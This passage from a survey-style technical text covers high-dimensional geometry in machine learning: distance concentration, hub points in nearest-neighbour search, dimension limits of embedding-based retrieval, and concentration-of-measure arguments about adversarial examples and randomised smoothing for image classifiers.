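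*Dimensionality's Blessing* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2018) treated this exception as the normal case and described the loss of contrast as a blessing for clustering. *Hierarchical Models* (Lin, 2020) then assumed that data arise in stages. For example, a general process for images produces dogs, and the process for dogs produces poodles. Each narrower group has a smaller variance than the one that contains it. If the narrowest group containing two points has variance v per coordinate, the squared distance between them in d dimensions is close to 2vd.

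Suppose the variance of each coordinate is 1 for all images, 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for poodles. The squared distance from one poodle is then about 1.2d to another poodle, 1.6d to a dog of another breed and 2d to an unrelated image. In 1,000 dimensions these distances have standard deviations below 0.1d, so the groups hardly overlap. In 100 dimensions the standard deviations are as high as 0.28d, and many distances from different groups overlap. With enough independent coordinates, ranking points by distance therefore ranks them by how closely they are related. *Shell Theory* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) develops this into a general framework in which almost all members of a class lie in a thin shell that excludes almost everything else.

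This doesn't contradict the theorem of Beyer and colleagues. With a few large classes, a fixed share of all pairs come from the same class and lie closer together than the rest, so the relative spread of distances doesn't shrink to zero. It can shrink to zero when there are so many classes that the data set contains no point from the query's class, and the nearest neighbour is then useless.

Lin tested the theory on image features from a ResNet. One test compared the variance of a group with the average variance of its subgroups plus the spread of the subgroups' centres. The two quantities agreed to within 4.1% for all eleven groups, but this is weak evidence, because they are equal by definition for any data when the subgroups have equal weight. In the two groups built from a data set with equal class sizes, they matched to three decimal places.

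A better test used a program that learned one class at a time by fitting a shell to its examples. On ten classes of animals and vehicles, it gave a random member of the class a higher score than a random non-member 95.8% of the time. The figure was 79.9% for a standard one-class method with the same features, and 94.9% for a neural network. When choosing among several classes, a stronger version that also used outside images had an average precision of 0.862, below the 0.899 of an ordinary linear classifier. So distances between learned features are informative, but the shells have no clear advantage over other ways of using them. Lin also notes that even these features have only a few hundred linearly independent dimensions, so each class forms a cloud rather than a thin shell.

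Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) argue in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* that concentration itself is not the main problem. They placed one outlier among 100,000 random points. When it was unusual in every coordinate, it stood out more as the dimension grew. They then fixed the dimension at 100 and varied the number of coordinates in which it was unusual.

If the data are Gaussian and the outlier has the value 2 in ten of the 100 coordinates and random values in the rest, we can expect about 2,400 of the 100,000 ordinary points to lie farther from the centre than it does. If it has the value 2 in about 25 coordinates, it typically lies farther out than all of them. Coordinates that carry no information make the outlier harder to find for the same reason that they make the groups in a mixture harder to find.

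In *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010) generated clustered data, mostly 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with up to 640 dimensions. The contrast between the nearest and farthest distances fell even when every coordinate helped to distinguish the clusters, but the order of the distances was still useful. Counting how many nearest neighbours two points share gave more stable results than the distances themselves. The shrinking ratio that Beyer and colleagues measured is therefore a poor guide to whether a search will work. Beyer and colleagues' experiments support their conclusion for queries unrelated to the data, but the 2010 experiments support their critics when many coordinates carry information about the clusters.

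### Hubs

Even when the order of distances is informative, some points turn up in far too many nearest-neighbour results. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied how often each point appears in the other points' lists of k nearest neighbours. The average is always k, but as the dimension grows, a few points, called hubs, appear in a very large number of lists.

Hubs arise because some points lie slightly closer to the centre than others. For standard Gaussian vectors, the squared distance from x to another point y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y. For a fixed y, |y|² is the same for every candidate x, so the nearest neighbour is the x with the smallest |x|² − 2x·y. Across the candidates, the standard deviation of |x|² is about √(2d) and that of 2x·y is about √(4d). Both grow as √d, so the advantage of a short vector doesn't fade in high dimensions, and it applies to every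 y.

The table gives the expected number of ten-nearest-neighbour lists that a point appears in, for 10,000 Gaussian points in very many dimensions.

| Squared length of the point | Expected number of lists |
|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above the mean | 0.04 |
| At the mean | 0.8 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations below | 89 |
| 3 standard deviations below | 480 |

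About 13 of the 10,000 points fall in the last row's range or beyond it, while half the points appear in less than one list on average. In 1,000 dimensions, a vector in the last row is only about 7% shorter than average. A music service that worked this way would keep recommending the same few songs and never recommend many of the others.

Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the hubs in this example, because all points on a sphere are equally far from its centre. Hubs remain if the data have a large shared mean, because vectors near the direction of the mean are closer on average to the others. Subtracting the mean before scaling fixes this.

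### Too few dimensions for search

Modern search systems often represent each document and each query by a single vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the query's. Here the problem may be too few dimensions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions embeddings need so that every set of k documents out of n can be returned for some query. They required the k documents to score higher than all the others by at least 2γ.

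For any two different sets, some document i is only in the first and some document j is only in the second. The query for the first set scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for the second scores j above i by at least 2γ. If all vectors have length 1, the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries then don't overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that the number of sets is at most (1 + 1/γ)^d.

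With a gap of 0.2 and a billion documents, returning every set of 10 takes at least 81 dimensions. The formula gives 713 for sets of 100 and 6,177 for sets of 1,000, and Weller and colleagues point out that the last figure exceeds the roughly 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings. But no number of dimensions can achieve a gap of 0.2 for sets of 100 or 1,000. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the best possible gap for sets of k documents is about 1/√k, which is 0.1 for sets of 100.

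They also proved that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to come within a constant factor of the best gap. Near-orthogonality explains why so few dimensions can work. If each document has a random direction and the query is the sum of its k documents' vectors, scaled to length 1, those documents score about 1/√k above the rest. Finding them is like reading k active features in superposition. For a query that asks for ten out of a billion documents, about 200 wrong ones score above the halfway mark between the two groups in 1,024 dimensions, and almost certainly none do in 2,048.

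If the gap can be arbitrarily small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return every set of k documents from a collection of any size, so five are enough to return every pair. But the gap can be too small to use. For a million documents, the construction that Bangachev and colleagues analysed guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶.

Weller and colleagues also adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, to see how many documents a given dimension could handle when every pair of documents has to be retrievable. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. These numbers depend on the training method as well as on geometry. Bangachev and colleagues found that training with the sigmoid loss succeeded in much smaller dimensions than training with InfoNCE, the objective used for those estimates.

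Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?". Each question has two correct answers, and all the answers come from the same 46 people. Embedding models struggled to rank even 20% of the correct answers in their top 100 results. When the collection held only those 46 people, the best embedding model ranked less than 60% of the correct answers in its top two results. Twelve dimensions are enough for this small version, and the models had between 1,024 and 4,096.

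The models therefore failed for some reason other than geometry. Training on similar questions raised the share of answers in the top ten from near zero to at most 2.8%. The keyword method BM25, which in effect gives every word its own dimension, came close to a perfect score on the full test, but on the small version its score fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the words. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 descriptions together with the questions and answered every question correctly.

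*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports the same pattern on realistic benchmarks, where embedding models often perform far below what the geometry of the document vectors allows. It also proves that learning to map queries to the right vectors can be computationally hard for a broad class of learning algorithms, even when suitable vectors exist.

Geometry limits retrieval more strictly when a query can have very many correct answers. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites an argument from Radon's theorem, which implies that any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups that no hyperplane separates. Returning every possible subset of n documents therefore takes at least n − 1 dimensions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs patterns of relevant documents for which one vector per document needs a dimension that grows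 exponentially with the size of the pattern. Some queries in these patterns must have exponentially many correct answers, because 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough for k answers. The paper proposes representing each document by several vectors.

### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a program get it wrong, such as a photograph with altered pixels that still looks the same to a person. Lin suggests that networks may rely on small differences spread over many coordinates, which would make them reliable on ordinary inputs but easy to fool on purpose.

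Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple version of this idea in 2014. Suppose a program adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and someone can change each input by at most ε. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, but if each change has the same sign as its weight, all the effects add up. For Gaussian weights, the total is then about 0.8√d times as large as with random changes, or 80 times in 10,000 dimensions. This argument explains why deliberate changes are much more powerful than random ones, but it doesn't show that every classifier has this weakness.

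In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues used concentration of measure to argue that a classifier's errors can make adversarial examples unavoidable. Consider a sphere of radius 1 in d = 10,000 dimensions and a classifier that is wrong on 1% of it, with the errors lying anywhere. As in the argument for Lévy's inequality, the set of a given size that grows least when widened is a polar cap. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins only 2.33/√d, or about 0.023, above the equator, so widening it by that distance covers half the sphere. At least half of all points therefore lie within about 0.023 of an error, and at least 99% lie within about 0.047. By comparison, two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart.

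Making the classifier more accurate helps surprisingly little:

| Share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong | Distance within which half of all points have an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.023 |
| 1 in a million | 0.048 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.060 |

Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A network could classify millions of random test points correctly and still make errors that a deliberate search could find. For several kinds of network, the errors were nearly as far from typical points as is theoretically possible at their error rate.

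Ali Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to any distribution on a sphere or cube whose density is nowhere too high. In a cube with coordinates between 0 and 1, the length of the harmful change stays fixed as d grows, while the distance between typical points grows as √d. Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues counted the changed coordinates instead of measuring the length of the change. If 10,000 coordinates are independent and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, changing about 152 coordinates on average is enough to cause an error. Both results rely on the same kind of concentration.

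### What measurements on images found

Images are not spread over a high-dimensional sphere. If they lay on a sphere with only 25 dimensions inside the larger space, the same argument would put half of them within 0.47 of an error, about 20 times as far as on the 10,000-dimensional sphere. Such a low-dimensional set also has unlimited density in the larger space, so the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing about it. Their experiments also suggested that fragility does not depend only on the number of dimensions. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits added dimensions without making classifiers correspondingly more fragile. Classifiers of small colour photographs were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of dimensions.

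In 2019, Mahloujifar, David Evans and others measured concentration in real image sets. They looked for a set of images that was as hard as possible to reach from the rest by small changes. In CIFAR-10, they found one that held about 6% of the images and grew to only about 18% when every pixel value could change by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. On a distribution as concentrated as the sphere, such a set could grow to include almost every point. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that stays right on about 82% of these images under attack, well above what the best classifiers of the time achieved.

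Two years later, Jack Prescott, Xiao Zhang and Evans found sets that grew even less, and concluded that concentration of the data could not explain how fragile the leading classifiers were. Ambar Pal and colleagues proved in 2023 that robust classifiers can exist because natural data occupy very small regions of the input space. These results do not show that training will find such a classifier.

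Progress in practice has been slow. By 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had trained a classifier that correctly labelled about 74% of CIFAR-10 photographs under attacks of the same strength. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling. People also reached only about 90% in their small test, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer shows its original class.

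In 2019, Nic Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used a version of the concentration argument that doesn't depend on how images are distributed, because it relies on the concentration of Gaussian noise added to an image. If a network is wrong on 1% of the noisy versions of a picture, with noise of standard deviation σ per value, then at least half of those versions lie within 2.33σ of an error. By comparison, the noise itself has a length of about 388σ for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Networks that make mistakes on noisy images must therefore have adversarial examples close to those images.

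Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used the same inequality to build a defence in the same year. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the classifier assigns a share p of all possible noisy copies to the winning class, no change to the image shorter than σ times the Gaussian quantile of p can alter the result. For p = 99%, that is 2.33σ. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the method guaranteed a correct answer on 49% of the images for any change of length below 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, is about a third of one brightness step per value.
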